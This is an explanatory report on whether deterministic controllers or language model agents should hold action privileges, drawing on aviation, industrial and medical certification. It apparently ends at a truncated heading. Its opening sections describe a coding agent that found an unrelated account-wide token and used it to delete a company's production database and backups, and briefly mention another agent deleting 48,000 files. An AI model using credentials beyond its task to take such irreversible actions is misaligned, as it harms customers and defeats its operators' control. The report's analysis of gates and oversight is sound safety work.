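# When a deterministic controller, rather than a language model agent, should hold an action privilege

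## What an action privilege is, and what determinism adds

A language model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, usually as calls to software tools, and receives the results as further input. A chosen action takes effect only if some component has the technical authority to carry it out, such as a database password, a write permission or the control line to a valve. That authority is an action privilege. Either an agent or a deterministic controller can hold it, where a deterministic controller is ordinary code that gives the same output for the same input and state and is small enough to analyse. Which of them should hold a given privilege depends mostly on what engineers can establish about each beforehand and on how serious a wrong action would be.

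### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It then found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. In nine seconds, the command deleted a volume, a unit of disk storage, that held live customer records.

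An access token is a digital key with which software proves that it has permission to act, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains. PocketOS had created this one to add and remove web domains. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that the token had account-wide scope, the broadest of four levels of access, and that Railway's interface ran any command that arrived with a valid token. Crane complained that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab wrote that it did, but that the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which one to pick. They agree on what this token could do. The agent therefore had the authority to delete any volume in the account, immediately and with no undo, and nobody at PocketOS knew that it did. Finding out what privileges an agent has requires reading the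 permissions on every credential it can reach, because the purpose a credential was created for does not reliably show what it permits.

PocketOS did have written rules. In its explanation afterwards, the agent quoted one that prohibited destructive "git" commands (git is a tool for managing versions of code) unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule does not cover a command to a hosting company. It was also only text for the model to take into account, and no code checked whether the agent followed it. Crane calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing". The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted as it did because, as Live Science points out, a model generates such statements from patterns in its training data and the conversation so far.

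### Who proposes and who executes

This report uses two examples throughout. The first is an airline service agent that talks to customers and can cancel their reservations. It comes from τ²-bench, a standard benchmark of simulated customer service. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) used the benchmark to study forbidden actions. The benchmark's cancellation tool checks that the reservation exists and then cancels it. Airline policy forbids some cancellations, depending on the fare class, the timing, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip, but that policy exists only in a document that the model is instructed to follow. If the agent calls the tool against policy, the tool cancels the booking and returns no error.

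The plant agent is an invented example. It sets the inflow to a water tank from which users draw varying amounts. It may do this well, for instance by filling the tank before a forecast peak in demand, but the tank overflows if the agent lets in too much water for too long.

In both settings there are three ways to place the privilege.

| Arrangement | Airline service agent | Plant agent |
|---|---|---|
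| The agent holds the privilege | The agent calls the cancellation tool and the booking is gone | The agent writes the valve setting directly |
| The agent holds it subject to a gate | Code checks the booking against the policy, then lets the call through or rejects it | Code compares the requested inflow with the current level, then lets it through or rejects it |
| A controller holds it and the agent advises | A cancellation program acts on the customer's own confirmed request; the agent explains the options | A level controller sets the valve; the agent suggests a target, which the controller can disregard |

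Reddy and colleagues use "gate" to mean a function that takes the tool's name, the call's arguments and the current state of the database, and returns either "allow" or "reject". It calls no model and writes nothing. In the design that Bhattarai and Vu (2026) describe in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, the model proposes an action from a fixed list, a program decides whether policy permits it, and a separate trusted component executes it. The model never holds the credential. It still initiates the action, though, so this is a gated design, and its guarantee is correspondingly narrow. Bhattarai and Vu prove that no model output can cause a denied action to be executed, provided that the checking program is correct and every action passes through it. They don't guarantee that the permitted actions are good ones. For example, a gate that checks only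 eligibility will allow the cancellation of an eligible booking that the customer wanted to keep, whereas a controller that acts only on the customer's confirmation will not.

Railway did not meet the condition that every action pass through the check. Its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours and let users review changes before they took effect, but the agent used an older programming interface that had neither protection. A fixed list of tools limits the kinds of action available to an agent, but a listed tool can still carry out forbidden actions, as the airline's cancellation tool does. Abdelwahab therefore overstates the safety of Railway's newer connection for agents in writing that it offers only a predefined set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

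### Four properties that people run together

A component is deterministic if the same input and state always give the same output. Engineers often use the word more broadly to mean that they trust a component, but predictability, simplicity and verification are separate properties. A component is predictable if somebody can tell in advance what it will do, or at least when it is likely to fail. It is simple if it is small enough for a person or a tool to analyse completely. It is verified if proof, exhaustive analysis or prescribed testing has shown that it meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do.

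Determinism, predictability and correctness are separate properties. The hash functions that protect passwords are deterministic, yet nobody can guess their output without running them. The long-run behaviour of a lottery machine is very predictable, even though each draw is random. A five-line cancellation rule is deterministic and simple, but if somebody typed "before" in place of the policy's "after", it will wrongly cancel bookings every day until somebody checks it.

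Railway's interface was ordinary code whose contract was to run any command from an authenticated program. It followed that contract when it deleted the PocketOS volume. Verifying the code against the contract would not have prevented the deletion, because the contract had no rule about production data. Moving a privilege from an agent to a deterministic component therefore helps only if the component enforces a specification that rules out the harm in question.

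An agent's predictability can be measured separately from its accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it every time, and many remained sensitive to harmless rewording of the instructions. The models had become better at stating how confident they were on average. On one of the two benchmarks, however, they had not become noticeably better at telling which attempts had failed, information an operator would need to know when to step in.

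### Why the same request gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one at random, favouring high scores. This random choice, called sampling, is the obvious source of variation. Setting the temperature to zero removes it by making the software always pick the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. The same input should then produce exactly the same output each time.

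A language model usually doesn't give the same answer every time it receives the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) describes sending one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged when 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

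The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the same request can land in batches of different sizes on different runs, and its scores then differ slightly. The same batch gives the same result every time, but a customer cannot see or control who else is using the server, so the output varies from the customer's side.

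Such small differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 prediction steps of a small model run alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of them, about 0.2%, and in every case the two leading scores had been less than 0.05 apart. But 53.8% of a small model's full answers to school mathematics problems differed somewhere between the two conditions. An agent's later steps build on its earlier ones, so one changed token can lead to a different tool call.

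Engineers can remove this variation if they run the model themselves. Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, and all 1,000 answers came out identical, but a test workload that had taken 26 seconds took 42. Higher numerical precision also works, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no changed tokens with it, but it roughly doubles memory and computation. They also tried training a model to avoid near-ties, which reduced the share of differing answers to 38.1% but made the model somewhat less accurate. In another of their results, the model showed no batch effect at an input length of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens, in smaller batches, more than half of its steps showed one, so a repeatability test run only at 512 tokens would have missed the problem.

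Customers of hosted models have fewer options. Anthropic states in its documentation that identical inputs may give different outputs even at temperature zero. According to OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, so customers cannot ask for greedy decoding. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* tested five hosted models ten times each on settings meant to be deterministic and found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

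### Why a repeatable model would still be unverified

Suppose an airline pays for the slower arithmetic and its agent becomes perfectly repeatable. The agent is then in the position that Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses for aircraft: a model that no longer changes after training is a fixed function from inputs to outputs. On any particular input it is right every time or wrong every time. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, defines its probability of failure as

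P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, P(x) is the probability that x occurs, and 1(x) equals 1 if the model answers x wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly. All the chance in this formula lies in which inputs turn up. None of it lies in the model.

The airline therefore learns nothing new by repeating a test. If one message in ten thousand leads to a forbidden cancellation, the failure rate stays at one in ten thousand only as long as customers keep writing as they do now. Once somebody posts the successful wording on a travel forum, P(x) for that message rises, and the failure rate rises with it, even though the model hasn't changed. An attacker who sends only that message succeeds every time.

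The airline also cannot test every input. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that small changes to a neural network's input may produce chaotic changes in its output, so a correct answer to one message is little evidence that the network will answer similar messages correctly. An engineer can often read ordinary code and work out how it will handle all inputs, but a trained network has no such text to read. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an aviation study of neural networks: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". The paper also lists random sampling as an obstacle to certification. Repeatable inference would remove the sampling, but the link between requirements and implementation would still be statistical.

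Repeatability is still useful because it lets engineers reproduce a failure and confirm that a fix works on the case that prompted it. But it doesn't show beforehand that the agent won't make an error. By contrast, if a gate compares four fields of a booking with four written rules, someone can check every combination in advance.

### Severity, reversibility and fallback

Not every privilege justifies that effort. An agent that may reorder a list of search results needs little supervision, even if it is erratic. The amount of evidence a component needs depends on severity, meaning how much harm a wrong action can do. Aviation has formalized this as assurance levels. Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's risk as the probability that it breaks a rule multiplied by the average severity when it does. They keep the result out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves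 safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look good in an average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic.

Severity depends partly on whether anyone can reverse the action, and that is often a design choice. At Railway, a volume deleted from the dashboard could be restored for 48 hours, but one deleted through the API could not. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API. The same command from the same agent would now do much less damage, even if the model and token had not changed. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in September, in *'I broke something'*, that another coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

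Being able to undo an action doesn't always prevent harm. Railway recovered the PocketOS data, but only after a Saturday when customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. A delay also protects only people who notice the problem in time, and a forbidden airline cancellation raises no error to alert them. The airline may have sold the seat by the time the passenger reaches the airport.

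Refusing an action also has consequences, so any gate needs a fallback for when it rejects the agent's request. This is easy for the airline. The booking stays as it is and a member of staff takes over the conversation, with some delay. It is harder for the tank. If a gate rejects the agent's new valve setting and nothing else happens, the valve stays where it was and water keeps flowing in at the old rate. Blocking the agent is safe there only if another component takes over the valve while there is still room in the tank.

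## How certification decides what evidence a component needs

Once an operator has judged how much harm a wrong action could do, it has to decide how much evidence to require before letting a component take that action. Aircraft manufacturers make this decision for every piece of software they install. The consequences of a failure determine the amount and kind of evidence required, and the manufacturer then checks whether the component's developers can supply it. If they can't, the manufacturer has to give the job to something else.

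### From a hazard to an assurance level

Engineers begin the assessment by listing the functions the aircraft has to perform, such as showing the pilots their altitude or holding a heading, and working out how each could fail. A function might stop or give a wrong output, and the crew might or might not notice. The engineers then place each failure in one of five severity classes according to its worst effect. The class sets a design assurance level, from A for the most severe to E for the least, for the software and hardware that perform the function. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), refers developers to two industry guidelines for these steps, ARP4754A and ARP4761.

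For software, the level then determines which objectives developers must meet from DO-178C, an industry standard published in 2011. For example, they may have to show that a test exists for every high-level requirement.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every statement, every outcome of every decision, and the separate effect of each condition |
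| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 69 | Every statement and every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew, possibly injuries | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No requirement |

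Levels A and B differ by only two objectives. The extra work at level A comes mostly from stricter testing and independent checks. Someone other than the author has to check 30 of the 71 objectives at level A, compared with 18 at level B. The difference between levels C and D is larger, because most of the objectives about detailed design and source code no longer apply at level D.

A level applies to a particular use of a component. Code that calculates altitude needs no safety evidence if it only feeds a map on the passengers' screens, but the same code may need level A evidence if an autopilot relies on it. The level also depends on who would be at risk from a failure. The FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control, which would be catastrophic on an airliner.

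The same assessment applies to the water tank. The function is to set the inflow, and it can fail by letting in too much water, too little, or the right amount too late. An overflow wets the grass if the tank stands in a field, but the same mistake by the same agent could kill patients if the tank stands above a hospital's electrical room. An aviation assessor would put the airline's service agent at level E because a wrongly cancelled booking endangers nobody, though the airline could build a similar scale based on money lost and passengers stranded.

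### Traceability and structural coverage

At the higher levels, certification relies heavily on two kinds of evidence. The first, requirements traceability, is a record that links each requirement to the more detailed requirements developers derived from it, then to the code that implements them and the tests that check them. Reviewers follow the links down to find requirements that nobody implemented, and up to find code that has no corresponding requirement. For example, if the tank's program opens the inlet every Sunday and no requirement calls for this, either a requirement is missing or the code is faulty.

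Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Developers write tests from the requirements, run them, and record which parts of the code ran. Any part that did not run may point to a gap in the tests or the requirements, or to a function nobody intended (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*).

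The strictest measure, which level A requires, is modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose the tank's program closes the inlet if the tank is nearly full, or if the level sensor has failed while the pump is running. A single test that closes the inlet runs the closing statement. Two tests, one that closes the inlet and one that leaves it open, cover both outcomes of the decision. The level A measure also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the result by itself, which here takes four tests out of the eight possible combinations:

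| Tank nearly full | Sensor failed | Pump running | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Close |
| No | No | Yes | Leave open |
| No | Yes | No | Leave open |
| Yes | No | Yes | Close |

The first and second rows of the table differ only in the sensor, the first and third only in the pump, and the second and fourth only in the water level. In each pair, the result changes too. If the programmer typed "or" where the rule needs "and", a running pump would be enough to close the inlet. Two tests with a working sensor and the pump off, one with a full tank and one with a half-empty tank, would cover both outcomes and pass, but the second row of the table would expose the mistake.

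### Why neither works for a neural network

A neural network's program consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and nearly all of it runs on every input. The network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers set by training. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen test input achieved 100% code coverage. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so measuring coverage by neurons instead of lines of code doesn't help. Developers can therefore meet the coverage objective at any level with almost no testing, so meeting it doesn't show that a network has been well tested.

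Traceability has the opposite problem, because developers can't achieve it at all. In ordinary software, a person derives each detailed requirement from a broader one and can explain the connection. Training produces a model's weights without that step. The FAA gives the example of a network with thousands of weights, none of which an engineer can trace to a higher-level requirement. Language models have billions of weights.

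A developer who tried to get round this by classifying the weights as configuration data, which DO-178C covers separately from code, would have to verify all the behaviour the data file produces. Dmitriev and colleagues consider that practical for a small table of settings but impossible for a large network.

Dmitriev and colleagues went through the standard objective by objective and concluded that a network that stays fixed in service can meet everything required at level D. In their proposed workflow, the developers write ordinary high-level requirements for what the network has to achieve, and treat the trained network itself as the detailed, low-level requirement that programmers turn into code. The objectives for low-level requirements don't apply at level D, so nobody has to explain the weights, but the developers still have to test the finished software against the high-level requirements.

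This result depends on level D's light requirements. For a minor hazard, the standard requires tests of the network's outputs but no explanation of how it works internally, even though the network is as hard to understand as it would be at level A. The same reasoning would support an operator giving a language model agent a low-stakes privilege based on ordinary testing, but not when the potential harm is major or worse.

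Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, suggest combining the level D evidence into a single score. Reviewers and automatic checks score each activity, such as preparing the data or testing robustness, and a weighted sum gives a total from 0 to 100, with 90 or more meaning "optimal assurance". They tried this on an image recognition system that identifies military and civilian vehicles from surveillance aircraft. Their checks found problems, including worse recognition in noisy images and users who had trouble interpreting the system's output in fast-changing situations. A weighted sum can hide such problems, however, because a high score for version control can offset a low score for robustness. DO-178C avoids this by requiring developers to meet each applicable objective separately.

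### EASA's approach

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote general guidance for machine learning before approving applications. It grades AI systems by how they share work with people. Systems at levels 1A and 1B assist a person, those at levels 2A and 2B work in a team with one, and those at levels 3A and 3B are advanced automation. This scale is separate from the A to E scale for harm. A level 1 system only gives advice, but it may still need strong evidence if a pilot has no time or means to check that advice.

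In place of the broken links between requirements and code, EASA has introduced what it calls learning assurance. Developers must show, through planned and systematic work, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the resulting model meets its requirements, copes with disturbances and works on inputs it did not meet in training. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for the manufacturers Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, this involves several kinds of evidence:

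- The developers define where and how the system will operate, and show that their data cover those conditions completely and carry correct labels.
- They test the trained model on independent data and give quantified limits for how much worse it may perform on new inputs.
- They keep records that connect each version of the model to the data and training run that produced it.
- They show that converting the model to run on the aircraft's own computer has not made it worse.

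These records let an investigator find which data led to a faulty model. They don't identify which weights implement a given requirement, so they replace only part of what traceability provides for ordinary code. A company that rents a language model from a provider also lacks access to much of this evidence. The airline in this report's example can test its agent, but it can't see the training data, so it can't show what the data covered.

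EASA's guidance up to 2024 set two limits on what it would accept at first. Learned components could not include items at the two highest assurance levels, A and B, and developers had to train them on labelled examples before the system entered service (offline supervised learning). Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that EASA does not allow less rigour merely because a learned component is a small part of a larger system. If a landing aid needs level C evidence and includes an image recognition network assigned the same level, the developers must provide full level C evidence for the network, however little of the software it makes up. The section on simplex architectures discusses whether a separate safety mechanism can justify assigning a lower level in the first place.

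That guidance did not cover language models. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA placed generative AI based on them in a "hybrid" category and left it for later issues. EASA also describes the paper as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, so it indicates what EASA expects but is not law.

### The European rules and the draft standard

EASA started turning the guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes it as a generic framework and says a second proposal would add rules for particular areas of aviation. NPA 2025-07 covers systems that assist people or work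 with them, so it leaves out advanced automation.

EASA planned to publish the second proposal in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). It had not appeared by 10 September 2026, when Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported on progress. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses. In June, EASA released a new draft of its concept paper, which it says adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3 systems. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, and developers use it widely to train language model agents. EASA has therefore begun to consider systems that act with nobody present, but only in draft guidance.

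Regulators also need a standard that does for learned components what DO-178C does for ordinary software. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has been working on one, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the limits of the first issue, which covers only models that are trained by supervised learning and don't adapt in service. Developers must first do the usual hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the assessment gives a level higher than C.

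Progress on the standard has been slow. The first ballot in SAE's committee ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the regulators, has not agreed even on initial guidance for levels A and B.

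### The FAA's case-by-case route and the Collins cruise-level adviser

The FAA took the opposite approach and began with individual products. Its existing regulations require a manufacturer to show that a system performs its intended function and that any failures have acceptable effects. The FAA expects these rules to be adequate for models that stay fixed after training, but it lacks an agreed way to show compliance. It therefore works with each applicant on an issue paper, which records the evidence both sides have agreed on for that project. The FAA intends to generalize from several such papers, starting with functions whose failure would do little harm.

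Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, provides the best-documented example. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an efficient altitude to the pilots. Collins replaced the demanding algorithm normally used for this calculation with a compact neural network. Collins and the FAA chose the function as a low-stakes trial. It was at level D because it only makes a recommendation and the pilot decides.

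Collins sent the FAA a white paper that described the network and its operating conditions, the data and training procedure, and test results for accuracy and reliability. They then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations, and the FAA approved an issue paper that covers several categories of equipment. As in Europe, the requirements were not relaxed for the network even though it was only one part of a larger piece of software. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who describe this case, conclude that novel algorithms can pass through existing processes. One of these researchers works for Collins, but the approved issue paper supports their conclusion up to level D.

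The case supports few broader conclusions, because the network stands in for an existing algorithm. Engineers can run the slow calculation on as many inputs as they need and compare the results, but no such reference exists for the correct reply to an upset airline customer. The network also holds no action privilege as this report uses the term, since it cannot change the aircraft's altitude. Newer cockpit products also leave the action to the crew. Ryan describes a finalist in an EASA competition, Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI, which helps crews compare options. Its developer promises that "the pilot remains the decision-maker".

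The FAA wrote in July 2024 that internationally agreed methods for certifying learned systems whose failure could do serious harm might be possible in three to five years (2027 to 2029). Eding Yi argues in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) that certification alone won't be enough even then, because the aviation sector also has to define what authority a certified system should have. For example, an air taxi's route planner may calculate excellent routes, but somebody still has to decide whether it may change the destination mid-flight.

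### Industrial plants

Factories and utilities use a different scale, set by IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with a numerical target for each level. A SIL 1 function that acts only when something goes wrong, such as a float switch that shuts the inlet of an overfull tank, may fail on at most one demand in ten. At SIL 4 the limit is one in ten thousand. Engineers can estimate such figures for hardware that wears out, but for software the standard instead lists techniques and how strongly it recommends each one at each level.

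The 2010 edition has very little on AI. One of its software tables lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and marks it as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. This is weak support for a general ban on AI in safety functions. The entry covers only one use, it predates modern neural networks, and developers may still use a technique the standard marks as not recommended if they justify the choice.

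In 2024, ISO and IEC published a fuller treatment, TR 5469, a technical report that gives guidance but sets no requirements. It puts an AI technology in Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards, in Class II if those standards don't fully cover it but engineers can identify other suitable methods, and in Class III if they can identify none. The report also grades how a system uses AI. At usage level A, the AI works inside a safety-related system, and at level B, developers use it as a tool to build one. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but could affect that function indirectly, and at level D, it is separated well enough to have no effect. ISO and IEC have also been developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to provide the requirements that the report lacks.

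Suppose the plant agent sets the inflow and a float switch independently shuts the inlet when the tank is nearly full. The switch performs the safety function. The agent is at usage level D only if it cannot influence the switch, so no credential it can reach may allow changes to the switch's settings. PocketOS found that this is easy to get wrong.

The agent can also affect safety without touching the switch, by making it operate more often. Suppose the switch fails on one demand in a hundred. If the tank nearly overfills once a year, it will overflow about once a century. If a careless agent brings it to that point every week, the tank will overflow about once every two years with the same switch. An engineer who designs a safety function for the previous controller's demand rate therefore has to check whether the agent will raise that rate.

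In December 2025, nine government agencies addressed language models in guidance on operational technology (OT), the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre led the work. The agencies write that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently in industrial settings, and that it can give operators plausible but false information. They therefore conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments".

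The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies offer no failure rates to support their wording. It applies specifically to safety decisions. Choosing when to fill the tank for tomorrow's demand is not a safety decision as long as something else prevents an overflow, so the plant agent can still do that job, which it does well. However, the agencies advise operators to limit active control by AI without a person involved, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. They associate language models mainly with business networks, where the models may work on data exported from the plant. They also prefer that the plant send data out without giving the AI system a standing connection back in.

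Their advice on fallbacks is more specific. Operators should have failsafe mechanisms that return any process using AI to conventional automation or manual control. They should set thresholds in advance for making that switch, such as a minimum quality for the AI's output. Their safety and incident procedures should cover how to bypass or replace the AI system. Staff also need to maintain their manual skills, which they may lose if they rely on AI for long enough. For the tank, the operator needs a threshold on the water level as well as on the quality of the agent's output, because an agent with an excellent record can still make one bad request.

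### Does a prescribed process show that a component is safe?

One objection to all these schemes is that they regulate paperwork. Regulators expect a failure condition that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. But a developer can meet all 71 objectives for level A without ever estimating how often the software will fail, and DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate. The certificate shows that competent people carried out certain reviews and tests, but not that the software meets the regulators' figure.

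According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that ED-324, the draft standard for machine learning, puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model they install. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the installed model. These include its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and how it behaves on inputs outside the conditions it was built for.

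Defenders of prescribed process reply that software should not be judged by a failure rate. A valve wears out and fails at a roughly steady rate, whereas a program's failure rate depends on which inputs it receives, as Pai's formula showed. SAE International and EUROCAE take the same view of trained models, treating a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The defenders therefore favor finding the mistakes before release. Testing could not establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours anyway, as the arithmetic in the section on verification costs shows.

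They can also point to aviation's safety record, which the FAA credits to clear responsibilities, disciplined engineering, thorough testing and analysis, and the management of risks in service. That record is strong evidence that the whole system works, but it cannot show how much DO-178C contributes, because aviation also relies on trained pilots, backup equipment and accident investigators. People also wrote almost all of the software behind that record. Reviewers cannot check a network's weights against its requirements as they can check that code, so the defenders' argument is much weaker for learned components, and the FAA is right to want measurements of the installed model too.

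The FAA and NASA have been exploring an approach to certification that relies less on prescribed steps. Under their Overarching Properties, a developer would use any suitable evidence to argue that the specified behaviour is what users need, that the component behaves as specified, and that anything it does beyond the specification is harmless. The FAA regards this last property, called innocuity, as the largest challenge for AI. The PocketOS deletion was a failure of innocuity, since nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

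With a small deterministic controller, an engineer can answer the objection more directly than any process could. The tank rule in the table above has three yes-or-no conditions, so the engineer can run all eight combinations on the installed program and compare each result with the specification. This is evidence about the component itself, and it holds however often each combination occurs. The engineer can also read the whole program to check that it does nothing else. The specification could still be wrong, or the sensor could misreport the level, so the hazard assessment has to cover both.

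## How regulators treat components that change after approval

An assurance level sets how much evidence a developer must gather, but that evidence covers only the component as tested. If the component later changes, the old results may no longer apply, so regulators have mostly either forbidden changes to components in service or required new evidence for each change.

Variation between runs is a separate and milder problem. Pai's formula gave each input a 1 or a 0, depending on whether a repeatable model gets it wrong. For a model that picks its words at random, f(x) can take the place of that number, where f(x) is the probability that the model fails on input x:

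P(failure) = Σ f(x) · P(x)

An airline can estimate this sum by testing because f stays the same between tests. If 2 of 10,000 realistic test conversations end in a forbidden cancellation, the airline can expect a similar rate in service as long as its customers behave like those in the tests. But if the model changes, f changes too, and the 10,000 conversations sampled only the old f. The new model may be better on average and still cancel bookings that the old one left alone.

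A frozen model that samples its words varies from run to run but doesn't change over time. A deterministic learning algorithm always reaches the same state from the same history, but it changes as it learns, and nobody knows in advance what its history will be. Regulators have good reason to be stricter about change than about variation, because variation means that developers need more tests, whereas change can make the tests they already have irrelevant.

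### Learned and learning systems in aviation

The FAA calls an AI system "learned" if it stays static in operation and "learning" if it keeps adapting. In its view, safety depends on whether the designer directly controls the algorithm. Developers assure a learned system before it enters service, then monitor it under the aircraft's ordinary safety programme. They may record data in flight to train a better version, but must assure each new version too. They must also reassess the system if operating conditions move outside the range they originally considered.

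None of this works for a learning system, because new versions appear in flight, where nobody can assess them. The developer would have to assure the learning process itself by showing that the system will stay safe whatever it learns. The FAA regards this as a research topic. It warns that such a system may learn something that is inaccurate or doesn't generalize, and get worse. For example, a plant agent that learns during a dry summer that the tank never overflows may be dangerous by autumn. The FAA suggests that learning systems may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or recurrent certification.

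The FAA acknowledges that this strictness limits how often developers can release updates, because they must assure each one. A known fault may therefore stay in service while they gather evidence for the fix.

EASA's initial limit to offline supervised learning also excluded systems that keep learning in service. EASA would initially accept unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, only at level D, the lowest assurance level that carries safety requirements. Methods for showing how such models perform on new inputs were less mature. The draft that EASA released in June 2026 adds reinforcement learning, but this doesn't imply that training continues in service, because a network can be trained by reinforcement and then frozen.

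A frozen model's failure rate can still change, because the distribution of its inputs can change. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) advised regulators to ask how an applicant will detect worsening performance and data drift, in which the inputs in service move away from those in training. It also listed configuration control, recording exactly which version is installed, as part of the evidence for an AI system.

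### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is more flexible. In December 2022, Congress allowed it to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application. In its final guidance for AI devices, issued in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to use the plan to describe the specific changes they intend to make, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess the changes' benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another.

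Suppose a company sells software that marks possible fractures on X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new models of X-ray machine. The plan would specify how the company collects the images, which ones it sets aside for testing, the minimum share of fractures the new version must find, the maximum number of false alarms, and how hospitals will learn of the update. The company couldn't use the plan to release a version that misses those targets, or one that also looks for tumours, because detecting tumours would change the device's intended use.

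Plans can cover changes that the software makes automatically, so a device that learns in service isn't ruled out in principle. However, the manufacturer has to say beforehand what the device may learn and how it will check the result, so open-ended learning becomes a series of tested updates. This works for the fracture software because doctors can establish the right answer for each test image. An airline could do the same for cancellations, where written rules settle which ones are allowed, but it would struggle to set a pass mark for "handles upset customers well".

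### Self-evolving behaviour in the EU Machinery Regulation

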